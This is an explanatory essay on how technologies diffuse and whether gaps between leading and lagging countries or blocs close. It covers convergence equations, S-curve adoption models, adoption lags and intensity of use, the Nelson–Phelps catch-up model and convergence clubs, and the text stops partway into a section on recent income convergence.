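# How new technology spreads, whether power gaps between rivals close, and when chance events make them permanent

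## The two assumptions and what follows from them

New technologies start in a few places and spread to the rest of the world over years or generations, a process economists call diffusion. Until it is complete, some actors lack the technology, and those who have it can use it to grow richer or win wars. The leader is the state, bloc or company that is ahead, the follower is the one behind it, and the frontier is the best technology anyone has at a given time. How long leaders stay ahead, and whether a temporary lead has permanent effects, are old questions in economics and military history. Philosophers who think about the distant future and analysts of artificial intelligence have taken them up more recently.

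The answers often rest on two assumptions. The first is that technology spreads at a constant rate, so that each year a follower acquires a fixed share of what it still lacks. The second is that gaps in power between rivals, whether in income, armies or political weight, shrink over time. The first does not imply the second, but people tend to conflate them because it seems to.

A follower can own a technology and still be weak if it uses it little. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND on rivalry over AI that could do any human job, Sytsma (2026) splits the income gap between two blocs into parts. In logarithms, the gap in income per person equals α times the gap in capital per person plus (1 − α) times the sum of the gaps in technology and in deployment. Here α is capital's share of output, and deployment means how far an economy puts the technology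 to work. If the technology gap is zero, α is 0.35, and the leader has three times the capital per person and twice the deployment, its income per person is 2.3 times the follower's. Total income also depends on population, so a small country that matches a larger leader's technology and living standard still has a smaller economy.

The historical record partly fits this pattern. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito compared how far countries had adopted various technologies. They found that countries converged by about 4 percent a year within a typical technology, and that the ranking of countries was much the same from one technology to the next. Both can be true if a country gains ground in every technology it already has but starts near the bottom again whenever a new one arrives.

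Gaps can also close without any technology spreading. In standard growth theory, poor economies gain on rich ones because capital has diminishing returns, so an extra machine adds more output where machines are scarce. In *Convergence across States and Regions*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1991) followed incomes in 47 US states and territories from 1880 to 1988 and found that the gap between a typical poor state and a typical rich one shrank by roughly 2 percent a year. Diminishing returns alone can account for that rate if "capital" includes education. Diffusion would speed up convergence, but they point out that differences in technology can also work against it by drawing capital and skilled people from poor places to rich ones. The rate at which incomes converge is therefore a poor guide to how fast technology spreads.

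### The gap equation

The simplest model that joins the two assumptions follows a single number, the gap g, and lets it shrink in proportion to its own size:

dg/dt = −λg + shocks

The gap between leader and follower is g = ln(L/F), the natural logarithm of the ratio of their levels of technology, income or power, L and F. The gap is 0 at parity, 0.69 for a 2-to-1 lead and 1.39 for a 4-to-1 lead. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 4-to-1 to 2-to-1 reduces the gap by the same amount as going from 2-to-1 to parity. If the two parties change places, g changes sign but keeps the same size. The convergence rate λ (lambda) is the share of the gap that closes per year. A shock is an unpredicted event that changes the gap at once, such as a war, a breakthrough or the death of a ruler.

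For technology, this is the first assumption almost word for word. For power, it is much stronger than the second assumption, that gaps shrink, because gaps can shrink at a varying rate or stop shrinking before they reach zero.

Without shocks, the solution is g(t) = g(0)e^(−λt). The gap halves every ln 2/λ years, or about 0.69/λ, whatever its initial size. If λ = 0.14, the half-life is just under five years. A 4-to-1 lead becomes 2-to-1 after about five years and 1.4-to-1 after ten, and after twenty the leader is 9 percent ahead. The gap never closes completely, but it soon becomes too small to matter for most purposes.

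| Convergence rate λ, per year | Years for a 4-to-1 lead to reach 2-to-1 (the half-life) | Years to reach 1.4-to-1 | Years to reach 1.1-to-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.04 | 17 | 35 | 67 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 69 | 134 |

The top row is fast by historical standards. It is near the rate of 0.126 a year, a half-life of 5.5 years, that Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, derived from the textbook growth model when they counted only physical capital. In their data, the actual rate for US states was about 0.02, the bottom row. The middle row is the average that Comin and colleagues report for technologies. A lead disappears within a career at the top row's rate, but at the bottom row's rate it lasts beyond the lifetimes of everyone who saw it begin.

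The gap also differs from the clock-time lead, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A follower growing by 3 percent a year needs 46 years to cover a 4-to-1 gap. At 30 percent, it needs fewer than five.

It is doubtful that λ is constant. Comin and colleagues found convergence three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. *Is the Speed of Convergence Constant?* estimates that a country far below its own long-run income level closes less than 1 percent of the distance per year, and a country near that level more than 4 percent, although the statistical test could not rule out a single speed. If the estimates are right, large gaps last longer than the equation implies. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's raw estimates for US states also vary widely, with −1.2 percent a year for the 1920s, when poor states fell further behind, and 3.7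 percent for the 1940s. Much of this variation came from shocks that hit some industries but not others. Once they allowed for each state's mix of industries, the estimate for the 1920s rose to 2.2 percent, and a common rate of about 2.5 percent for all periods narrowly passed the usual test.

Shocks also open new gaps while old ones close, so a positive λ does not guarantee that rivals end up equal. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation σ, the typical gap settles at σ/√(1 − e^(−2λ)). Barro and Sala-i-Martin use this formula for the spread of incomes across many economies, and it works equally well for two rivals. With yearly shocks of around 10 percent and λ = 0.14, one side will typically be about 22 percent ahead. With λ = 0.02, the typical lead is about 1.7-to-1. A war can push the spread well above its usual level, after which it drifts back. Barro and Sala-i-Martin give the example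 of the American Civil War, a shock that hit a whole group of economies together and set the southern states back relative to the northern ones. They also compare the process to a sports league, where weak teams tend to recover and champions tend to slip, yet every season has a first place and a last. Lasting inequality is therefore compatible with the equation. Evidence against it would be the same party staying ahead far longer than λ implies, or a gap that widens with no new shock to explain it.

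### If the equation holds, rival histories rejoin

A shock of size u adds u to the gap today. After t years, ue^(−λt) of that increase remains, regardless of other shocks, because the effects of separate shocks add up in this equation.

Two histories can have different early leaders but identical later shocks. In one, country A makes a breakthrough first and leads country B by 4-to-1. In the other, an accident in a laboratory or on a battlefield gives B the same lead over A. At λ = 0.14, an edge of only about 0.1 percent remains from either initial lead after fifty years. At λ = 0.02, the same fading takes 350 years, which is long in politics but short on a scale of millennia. By then the balance between A and B is nearly the same in both histories, though they may still differ in religion, language and much else that g does not measure. Who led first and who was lucky therefore hardly affect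 the balance in the distant future, and a lower λ only delays this convergence.

This is the convergence view. Sytsma describes a version of it, without endorsing it, in which advanced AI is transformative but "ultimately diffusive". In this version, rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, early advantages erode, and the main open question is how fast. Sytsma contrasts this with the view that a leader in AI might entrench its position permanently, so that a head start becomes a lasting limit on what the rival can do.

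Moral philosophers discuss a close relative of the convergence view, called "washing out". It is an objection to longtermism, the position that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define the washing-out hypothesis as the claim that the expected difference in value between two actions decays over time, fast enough for near-term effects to dominate. They accept it for some decisions but reject it for the choices now facing society as a whole. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, is more sympathetic and defends "persistence skepticism", the view that most actions have no large lasting effect on the long-term future. One piece of evidence is that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. (Thorstad uses "washing out" only for the cancelling of possible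 good effects against possible bad ones.) Schwitzgebel (2023) has the most radical view, arguing in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that any action available today will have a non-negligible good influence on the world a billion years from now.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney puts the worry into a formula to estimate how serious it is. Suppose someone moves the world into a better state. Events that cancel the difference then occur at a constant rate r. Each one either ends that state or would have brought it about even if the effort had failed. The probability that the difference survives to time t is e^(−rt). The gap equation gives the same curve, but there every lead shrinks a little each year. In Tarsney's model, the difference stays whole until an event removes it entirely, and only the average over many possible futures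 declines smoothly.

The phrase "wash out" can mean two things. An effect may fade, or it may persist and grow in a direction nobody could have predicted. Greaves and MacAskill regard the claim about actual effects as false and take only the claim about expected effects seriously. A driver who hits one pedestrian rather than another may change who governs a century later, but still have had no reason to expect the change to be for the better. The gap equation is a claim about what actually happens. Someone could reject it, believing that small accidents decide which power dominates the future, and still agree with Schwitzgebel that no one can use that belief to decide what to do.

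Doubt about the convergence view starts from its reliance on the past. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill grants that civilisation has been in constant flux so far but denies that the flux must continue. He compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball still ends up in one slot. He also names technologies and political changes that might end this flux. Even without these examples, a decay rate estimated over a period in which no lead became permanent cannot, on its own, show that none ever will.

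### Two meanings of "irreversible"

A lead can become irreversible in two quite different ways, and arguments about AI and great-power rivalry often slide from one to the other.

The gap keeps growing if being ahead speeds up the leader more than diffusion helps the follower, so that a positive number replaces −λ in the equation. If the gap grows by 5 percent a year, a lead of 1.1-to-1, which one lucky year might produce, becomes 3.2-to-1 after fifty years and about 180-to-1 after eighty. If the other side had had the lucky year, it would have the 180-to-1 lead instead. Such a gap is self-reinforcing. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the case where economic feedback widens a lead until nothing the follower can feasibly do will restore the balance in time to matter. The definition makes an explicit exception for large outside shocks, and a big enough one could still close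 or reverse the gap.

The other possibility is an event that nobody can undo, such as the extinction of a people or the permanent defeat of a rival. Mathematicians call a state absorbing if a process can enter it but cannot leave. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls back and forth until it drops into a hole and then stays there. Few political situations are absorbing in the strict sense, since defeated countries sometimes recover. Greaves and MacAskill use the looser idea of a persistent state, in which the world can be expected to remain for an extremely long time.

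Either route produces path dependence, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on the order and accidents of earlier events. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, the economic historian Paul David ties the term to "non-ergodic" random processes, in which the long-run odds depend on the path so far. The gap equation is ergodic when λ is positive, because its long-run odds are the same wherever the gap began.

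An absorbing state can make an early lead matter even while the gap is closing at the expected rate. Suppose a follower has a 1 percent risk of permanent defeat in every year that the leader is more than twice as strong, and no risk after that. If the leader starts out four times as strong and λ = 0.14, the risk lasts five years and adds up to about 5 percent. If λ is 0.02 instead, the risk lasts 35 years and adds up to about 30 percent.

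## How fast technology spreads

The gap equation treats technology as one quantity that a follower acquires at a steady pace. Diffusion researchers usually study one technology at a time and count who has it. For them, a "constant rate" can mean at least four things, and an early lead fades very differently under each.

### Four versions of a constant rate

Let F be the share of potential users who have adopted a technology, so that F runs from 0 to 1, and let t be the time in years since it became available. The simplest model gives everyone who has not yet adopted the same chance p of adopting each year, whatever other people do:

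F = 1 − e^(−pt)

Adoption is fastest on the first day, when no one has adopted yet, and slows from then on. This version is the most similar to the gap equation, because the share that has not yet adopted, 1 − F, shrinks by the same proportion every year.

Few technologies start that fast. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches traced the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest and found an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling-off once few farmers remained to convert. Edwin Mansfield (1961) took the same approach to twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required firms to buy new equipment. The usual formula for such an S is the logistic curve:

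dF/dt = kF(1 − F)

The number of new adopters depends on the share of people who already have the technology and can pass it on, F, and the share who still lack it, 1 − F. The constant k sets the steepness of the adoption curve. A non-adopter's yearly chance of adopting is kF, which rises as the technology spreads. With k = 0.16, that chance is 0.16 percent when one person in a hundred has the technology and 8 percent when half do.

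What does grow at a constant rate is the odds, F/(1 − F), meaning the number of adopters per non-adopter. Dividing both sides of the equation by F(1 − F) shows that the logarithm of the odds rises by k per year. At 10 percent adoption the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The time T between the two therefore satisfies e^(kT) = 81, so

T = ln 81/k ≈ 4.39/k

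With k = 0.16, going from 10 to 90 percent takes 27.5 years.

A logistic curve cannot start by itself, because nothing happens while F is zero. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, allowed for a start in his 1969 model of how consumers take up new durable goods:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here p is the chance that someone adopts without copying others, perhaps because of an advertisement, and q is the strength of imitation. The model reduces to the one with a fixed yearly chance of adoption when q = 0, and to the logistic curve when p = 0.

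In the last version, the follower stays a fixed D years behind the frontier, so the follower's F(t) equals the leader's F(t − D). The gap never closes as long as the frontier keeps moving. If the frontier advances by 2 percent a year and D is 15 years, the leader stays 35 percent ahead.

| Model | What stays constant | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly chance, p = 0.08 | Each non-adopter's chance of adopting | 1.3 | 9 | 29 |
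| Bass, p = 0.01 and q = 0.15 | The strength of outside influence and of imitation | 6 | 18 | 31 |
| Logistic, k = 0.16, starting at 1% | The growth rate of the odds | 15 | 29 | 42 |
| Fixed lag of 15 years behind the logistic row | The delay | 30 | 44 | 57 |

The fixed-chance and logistic curves in the table both take 27.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption, but the fixed-chance curve reaches 10 percent in about sixteen months, while the logistic curve takes fifteen years. A forecaster who knows only the time from 10 to 90 percent therefore knows little about how long a leader has the technology almost to itself.

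λ also changes over time, even if k is constant. Suppose that two countries both follow the logistic curve with k = 0.16 and the follower starts 15 years late. When 1 percent of the leader's population has the technology, that share is 11 times the follower's. When the leader reaches 50 percent, 29 years later, the ratio is still 6-to-1. It then falls to 2-to-1 in 14 years and to 1.1-to-1 in another 15. In the gap equation, λ is about 1 percent a year in the first period, 7 percent in the second and 13 percent in the third. Someone who measured λ on a young technology would therefore conclude that the leader is safe for generations, while someone who measured it on an old technology would conclude that leads hardly matter.

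An S-shaped curve also doesn't show why people adopt when they do. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, sort the explanations into two groups. In the first, adopters influence each other, for instance because experience with the technology spreads and reduces uncertainty. In the second, adopters differ in when the technology becomes worthwhile for them. Large firms with skilled staff reach that point earlier than small ones, so a steady fall in price can produce an S-curve without any imitation. A leader that keeps its experience secret from rivals would slow the first process more than the second. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, argues for treating S-curves as empirical regularities and warns that careless use can make contested, path-dependent processes look inevitable.

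### Speed varies with the technology and its date

Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of speed in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. They started with 5,990 data series, each following one technology in one country, covering 130 technologies and 228 countries in total. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and kept 1,750 for the analysis. (The methods section of the manuscript, which the journal released before editing, gives 1,555 out of 5,599.) The median k was 0.16, the value in the examples above.

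It was far from constant over time. The median k rose from 0.10 for technologies commercialised in 1743, the earliest in the data, to 0.61 for those of 2011, the latest. In years from 10 to 90 percent, that is a fall from 44 to 7.2. The kind of technology matters as well:

| Category | Median k | Years from 10% to 90% | Range for the middle half of the series, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 | 40 to 88 |
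| Space and defence | 0.09 | 49 | 34 to 73 |
| Transport | 0.12 | 37 | 27 to 49 |
| Appliances | 0.13 | 34 | 20 to 49 |
| Digital | 0.26 | 17 | 13 to 21 |
| Energy supply | 0.26 | 17 | 9 to 34 |

The years are calculated from the values of k that Greene and colleagues report. The figure for space and defence is based on only 23 series, but it is a reason not to assume that military technologies spread as fast as consumer electronics.

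Small, cheap, standardised and short-lived technologies spread faster than large, complex ones that need tailoring to each site. Country characteristics mattered less. A measure of state capacity, roughly a government's ability to carry out its policies, explained 2 percent of the variation in speed on its own, and national spending on research and development had no significant relationship with speed. No combination of traits, including the type of technology, when it appeared and which country was adopting it, explained more than 32 percent of the variation.

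The acceleration is probably real, though its size is less certain. When a technology is still spreading, its ceiling has to be estimated from incomplete data, and an estimate that is too low makes k too high. Newer technologies are the most likely to have unfinished curves, so this error would exaggerate the trend. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) also reports biases in the standard way of estimating these curves. Greene and colleagues, however, checked that their results held for series of equal length. Separate evidence comes from a study by Van den Bulte (2000) of 31 electrical household goods introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996, described in *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation.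 By the 1980s the time had roughly halved. Because the study covered only one country, differences between countries cannot explain the change. Products spread faster partly because incomes rose and because some products could use existing networks.

The 10-to-90 measure leaves out the early years, which can be the longest part of a technology's spread. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, clean energy technologies typically take decades to reach 1 percent of their market. Nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France, while direct reduction, a way of making iron that uses less coal, took six decades. The leader in such a technology may have a long time to use its lead before adoption speeds up.

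### Does the curve have the right shape?

Greene and colleagues tested how fast technologies spread, not whether the spread follows a logistic curve. They dropped every series in which that curve explained less than 95 percent of the variation, or in which the growth rate, k, was negative or above 1. This removed more than two-thirds of the series before the analysis, so the results apply only to technologies whose spread already looks logistic.

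Comin and colleagues tested whether technologies spread along an S-curve by trying to fit logistic curves to 5,700 combinations of a technology and a country. They counted 3,507 failures. In 1,319 cases, the data curved too little to fit any S. In several hundred more, the fitted curve implied something absurd, such as a country adopting a technology before it was invented. Another 1,171 cases involved technologies such as electricity and air travel, whose use per person has no fixed ceiling. The researchers excluded this last group based on their own judgement about which ceilings move, so the exact count is debatable, but the failure rate would be high even without these cases.

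Of the curves they managed to fit, 92 percent explained more than 90 percent of the variation. Comin and colleagues give this little weight because the curve and the data both trend upward, so they will agree closely even if the curve has the wrong form. The same objection applies to the 95 percent filter in the later study.

The failures arise because Comin and colleagues wanted to measure how intensively people use a technology as well as how many adopt it, and a curve with a ceiling describes such data poorly. The share of farmers planting hybrid corn stops rising once every farmer plants it, but air travel keeps growing after every country has an airline, because people fly more often and further.

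Newer evidence supports the S-curve. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) find "remarkably universal" shapes among 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their preferred curve is a more flexible version of the logistic that need not be symmetrical. Its forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and starting from 5 percent diffusion. That is good for a long-range forecast, but an error of that size could make a 2-to-1 lead look like parity. Choosing mature technologies also favours the S-curve, because a technology whose use never levels off is unlikely to count as mature.

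Wind and solar power fit less well. In *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues find that after an initial burst, wind and solar grow unevenly for a long period, by about 0.7 percentage points a year. In tests on past data, forecasts based on this pattern were more accurate than fitted S-curves. Growth by a fixed number of percentage points a year is another kind of constant rate, and none of the four formulas describes it.

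### Arrival is one thing and use another

Counting the countries that have adopted a technology doesn't show how widely each one uses it. Comin and colleagues estimate that France reached the 1910 US level of telephones per person 45 years later, Brazil 65 years later and India 90 years later. Tanzania had still not reached it when they wrote in 2006. All four countries had telephones long before these dates.

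Economists therefore separate two delays. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Intensity of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has it. Records of first use are patchy, so researchers infer both from the path of later use. In simplified form, the curve that they fit is

ln(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

where t is now the calendar year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. Use grows quickly just after the technology arrives, when t − τ − D is small, and later settles down to the steady rate b. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently, which is how the method dates the arrival. A longer lag moves the whole curve to the right. Lower intensity reduces a and moves it down, and no amount of waiting moves it back up.

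*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses this method to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. A 2008 draft, which estimated an average lag of 47 years, attributes 54 percent of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and 18 percent to differences between countries. Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries in the data, so computers and post-war globalisation, the usual explanations for fast diffusion, cannot have started the trend.

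Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, added intensity and found the two measures moving in opposite directions. They covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although Japan is among them, with everyone else. Lags converged. The average was 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles and 6 for the internet, and the fall was steeper outside the West, by 1.1 percent for each later year of invention against 0.8 percent within it. Intensity diverged. For each later year of invention, non-Western intensity fell by another 0.5 percent relative to the West, which adds up to a drop of about 40 percent over a century. Across all technologies it averaged 47 percent of the Western level. (This is an index that the model derives from the height of each curve, so it does not mean 47 percent as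 many machines.)

Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, mostly because the data began too late to show the bend. They found the divergence in every alternative specification they tried, at between 0.4 and 0.9 percent a year. They calculate that the two trends together can account for three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the West and the rest since 1820.

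Their curve also leads to a different prediction from the gap equation. Suppose the leader adopts a technology at once, the follower adopts it 30 years later, and c equals 1, which is near the value their calibration implies. Forty years after the invention, the leader uses the technology four times as much as the follower. The ratio falls to 2-to-1 after 60 years and 1.3-to-1 after 120, so the head start fades, but ever more slowly. If lower intensity also halves the height of the follower's curve, the ratios become 8-to-1, 4-to-1 and 2.7-to-1, and they never fall below 2-to-1. A researcher who saw only the first 60 years would see rapid convergence and might well expect it to continue to parity.

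### What changed with mobile networks

A 2026 WIPO report updated these findings. Fink and colleagues, who wrote the working paper behind it, used nearly the same method and added electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile networks, for a total of 31 technologies. They say adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Their own estimates suggest an even steeper fall, because the only inventions after 2000 in the data are 3G and 4G networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years.

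Some recent technologies were still slow to arrive. Electric cars took 37 years on average, counting from a 1973 prototype, and solar power took 56 years from the first silicon cell. Part of the apparent speed-up also arises because long lags for newer technologies could not yet be observed. In 2023, for example, no one could have seen a 50-year lag for a technology from 2009. But this cannot explain lags as short as two years in the countries with usable estimates, or the earlier decline in lags that Comin and Hobijn found.

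Fink and colleagues confirm that developing economies fell further behind in how intensively they use technologies invented before 1990, by about 0.3 percent for each later year of invention. For technologies invented since then, developing economies instead gain 1.2 percent with each later year. WIPO calls this a dramatic reversal and sees digital technology as an opportunity to narrow historical gaps.

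The evidence for a reversal is thin. The only technologies from after 1990 are the 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and their data measure how many people live within reach of a signal, so a villager who lives near a 4G mast and owns no phone counts the same as someone who streams films all day. Coverage also cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gap has to close once the rich countries reach that limit. On this measure, developing economies' intensity for 4G is 135 percent of the advanced economies' level. For the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, all invented between 1973 and 1983, the same study's figure is only 43 to 50 percent. Wind power is better evidence of convergence, with a figure of 99 percent, because the data measure electricity generated, but they cover only 32 countries. WIPO cautions that some of the narrowing may reflect the low cost and easy scaling of the newer technologies,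 and that its list of technologies is incomplete.

Even in mobile networks, each new generation reopens the gap. In 2023, 74 percent of Europeans had access to 5G, compared with 12 percent of Africans. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, but richer countries generally use generative AI more. So the gap in intensity of use has begun to narrow, but only for a few technologies that run on cheap or existing infrastructure. Whether the two-century trend has reversed will depend on technologies that are harder to install and have no upper limit on use.

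### What a modeller may assume

For a single technology in a single country, a constant k is a reasonable approximation once adoption has passed the first few percent, if adoption is measured as a share with a natural ceiling. The value of k should come from similar technologies of similar age, with a wide margin of error. Using the overall median of 0.16 for every technology would overestimate the typical speed of infrastructure by a factor of two and underestimate that of digital technology by at least a third.

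The assumption does not hold across centuries, and extrapolating the acceleration is no safer. Comin and colleagues found that the average rate of spread rose after 1925 from 2.4 percent a year to 6.7 percent. That rise was more sudden than steady, and it partly reversed. Technologies invented between 1951 and 1975 averaged around 8 percent a year, while those from the last quarter of the century averaged less than 4 percent.

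A changing λ does little on its own to weaken the convergence view, because it affects only how long an old gap takes to fade. Two other findings weaken it more. The lasting difference in intensity keeps the gap from closing completely, and new technologies keep arriving, with the follower starting far behind again in each one.

These fresh starts can keep the overall gap from closing. Suppose the leader starts every new technology with a 4-to-1 advantage, new technologies arrive at a steady pace, and an economy relies equally on all those from the past fifty years. If each gap closes by 2.4 percent a year, the average gap across these technologies stays at about 2.2-to-1 indefinitely. At 6.7 percent, it stays at about 1.5-to-1. The average gap narrows while the closing rate, λ, is rising and stops narrowing when λ levels off.

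This permanent gap depends on the same country adopting every new technology early. If luck decided who adopted each one early, the advantages would tend to cancel out and the two countries would take turns being ahead. A model of a lasting lead therefore needs an assumption about who gets the next technology first, because no diffusion rate determines that.

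## How followers catch up in productivity and income

A follower has an advantage over the leader because it can copy what others have already invented. Copying a technology or a business practice is almost always cheaper and easier than creating one, as a column in Asharq Al-Awsat points out, and the further behind a country is, the more it can copy. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, quote the economist Paul Krugman, who observed that Japan after the Second World War grew much faster than the countries that caught up with Britain in the late nineteenth century. South Korea then grew faster than Japan had, and China faster still, each with a larger backlog of technology to draw on than the country before it.

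Many countries have left most of the backlog of technology unused. Rodrik (2011) found that the income gap between developing and rich countries was as wide as in 1950, so the scope for catching up was as large as ever, but he expected most of it to go unused. Krugman says that some countries have, and others lack, a mysterious "it" that lets them use advanced technology. Absorptive capacity is economists' term for the ability to find, understand and apply what others know. Part of this ability comes from education, the starting point of the standard model of catching up.

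### The Nelson–Phelps model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, took their evidence from American farming, where farmers with more schooling adopted productive innovations earlier. These farmers understood farm journals and seed companies' claims better, so they were less likely to adopt a bad idea. A farmer with little schooling was prudent to wait until better-educated friends had succeeded with an innovation. Nelson and Phelps concede that some of the correlation between schooling and early adoption may be spurious, because prosperous and progressive families could also afford more education.

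They proposed two models. One is the fixed lag from the previous section, with a shorter lag for better-educated followers. They found it unsatisfactory because the lag did not depend on how much the follower stood to gain. In the other, the follower's technology A rises each year by a fixed share c of its distance from the frontier T:

dA/dt = c(T − A)

The constant c measures absorptive capacity and rises with education. The frontier grows at a constant rate g. (In this model, g is a growth rate and no longer the gap.)

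Dividing both sides by A gives the follower's own growth rate, c(T/A − 1). With c = 0.05, a follower at a quarter of the frontier grows by 15 percent a year, and one at half the frontier by 5 percent. Growth slows as the follower gets closer, and the catching up ends when the follower grows only as fast as the frontier:

c(T/A − 1) = g, so A/T = c/(c + g)

If g = 0.02, the follower settles at 0.05/0.07, or 71 percent of the frontier. Because both now grow at rate g, the follower needs ln(T/A)/g years to reach the frontier's present level. The clock-time lead is therefore

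ln((c + g)/c)/g = ln(1.4)/0.02 ≈ 17 years

The distance from this resting point shrinks at a rate of c + g, or 7 percent a year. A follower that starts at 25 percent of the frontier reaches 48 percent after ten years, 60 percent after twenty and 70 percent after fifty, and then barely changes.

| Absorptive capacity c, per year | Follower's long-run level, as a share of a frontier growing by 2% a year | Clock-time lead, in years |
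|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 83% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 71% | 17 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 35 |
| 0.01 | 33% | 55 |
| 0.0025 | 11% | 110 |

Diffusion at a constant rate thus produces a constant gap, not parity. The gap equation gave a different result because it assumes that the follower automatically matches the leader's current growth and also closes part of the gap. In the Nelson–Phelps model, the follower has to copy just to keep pace, and at 71 percent of the frontier, copying raises its productivity only as fast as the frontier advances.

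The gap can close in two ways. If the frontier stops moving, any follower with a positive c eventually reaches it, however poorly educated. The follower can also innovate. If its own inventions add i a year to its growth, the long-run ratio becomes c/(c + g − i). With i = 0.01, the follower in the example settles at 83 percent instead of 71. It reaches parity only if i = g, that is, if it invents as fast as the leader.

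The model of technology also applies fairly directly to income. If the two countries have the same ratio of capital to output, income per worker is proportional to A. The bottom row of the table then implies a 9-to-1 income gap, about what Patel and colleagues report between the United States and India in 2017. But India was gaining on the United States at the time, so the gap had not settled at that level. Poor schooling alone is also unlikely to explain a c of a quarter of a percent, and lack of capital surely explains some of the gap.

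### Absolute and conditional convergence

Absolute (or unconditional) convergence means that poorer countries grow faster than richer ones on average, whatever else differs between them. Conditional convergence is weaker and means only that each country approaches its own long-run level, which may be far below the frontier.

The Nelson–Phelps model shows how conditional convergence can hold while the gap between a richer and a poorer follower widens. Suppose one follower has c = 0.05 and has reached 60 percent of the frontier, while another has c = 0.01 and has settled at 33 percent. The richer one grows by 3.3 percent a year and the poorer one by 2 percent, both as conditional convergence predicts.

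Barro and Sala-i-Martin found absolute convergence of 2 percent a year among US states. Across countries, according to Patel and colleagues' summary, Barro and Sala-i-Martin found no absolute convergence, and found a similar rate only after allowing for differences in school enrolment and government consumption. Using a longer historical record, Barro later estimated this conditional rate at 1.7 percent. Conditional convergence means that each country approaches its own long-run income level, while the gaps between those levels can stay the same forever.

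### Convergence clubs

In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower with low absorptive capacity ends up poor but still grows as fast as everyone else in the long run. The model does not easily explain why some countries fell further and further behind after the mid-nineteenth century. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2002), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, trace this divergence to a change in innovation, as technology became more scientific and countries needed "modern R&D" to advance it.

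In this theory, countries then fall into convergence clubs, groups whose members approach a common path. One group does research at the frontier. Another implements technology developed elsewhere and eventually grows at the same rate as the researchers, though inequality between the two groups increases before then. The remaining countries grow more slowly forever, so their income falls towards zero relative to the leaders'. Once modern R&D arrives, a country may have only a limited time to build the institutions that support it.

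A small change to the Nelson–Phelps equation, simpler than Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes's own model, shows how such a window can close. Suppose absorptive capacity depends on how advanced the follower already is, so that c = 0.1(A/T)². The follower's growth rate is then 0.1(A/T)(1 − A/T), which exceeds the frontier's 2 percent only when A/T is between 28 and 72 percent. A country that starts at 30 percent climbs towards 72 percent, while one that starts at 25 percent keeps falling further behind. They diverge slowly, reaching 32 and 23 percent after fifty years. A shock that pushes a country from 30 to 25 percent therefore has a permanent effect, although the same shock would fade in the original equation.

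The evidence for clubs is suggestive. Stoellinger (2023) tested whether the effect of being behind depends on a country's human capital, meaning the education and skills of its people. The study found two thresholds that divide countries into three groups. The catch-up effect was strongest in the middle group, as the theory predicts for countries that imitate. *Convergence, divergence, convergence clubs* (Caminati, 2018) presents an earlier classification by Mayer-Foulkes, which has five clubs that largely follow regional lines, with Western Europe and North America in one and sub-Saharan Africa in another. Incomes converged mainly within the clubs, but these data cover 1960 to 1997 and end just as growth in poor countries was picking up.

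### Two decades of catching up

Before the 1990s, there was little evidence of absolute convergence. The ratio of US to Indian income rose from 17-to-1 in 1950 to nearly 30-to-1 in 1990. Two teams of economists then found that the pattern had changed.

Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, measured how growth over ten years depended on initial income, for successive periods since 1960. Incomes diverged by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 but converged by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015.

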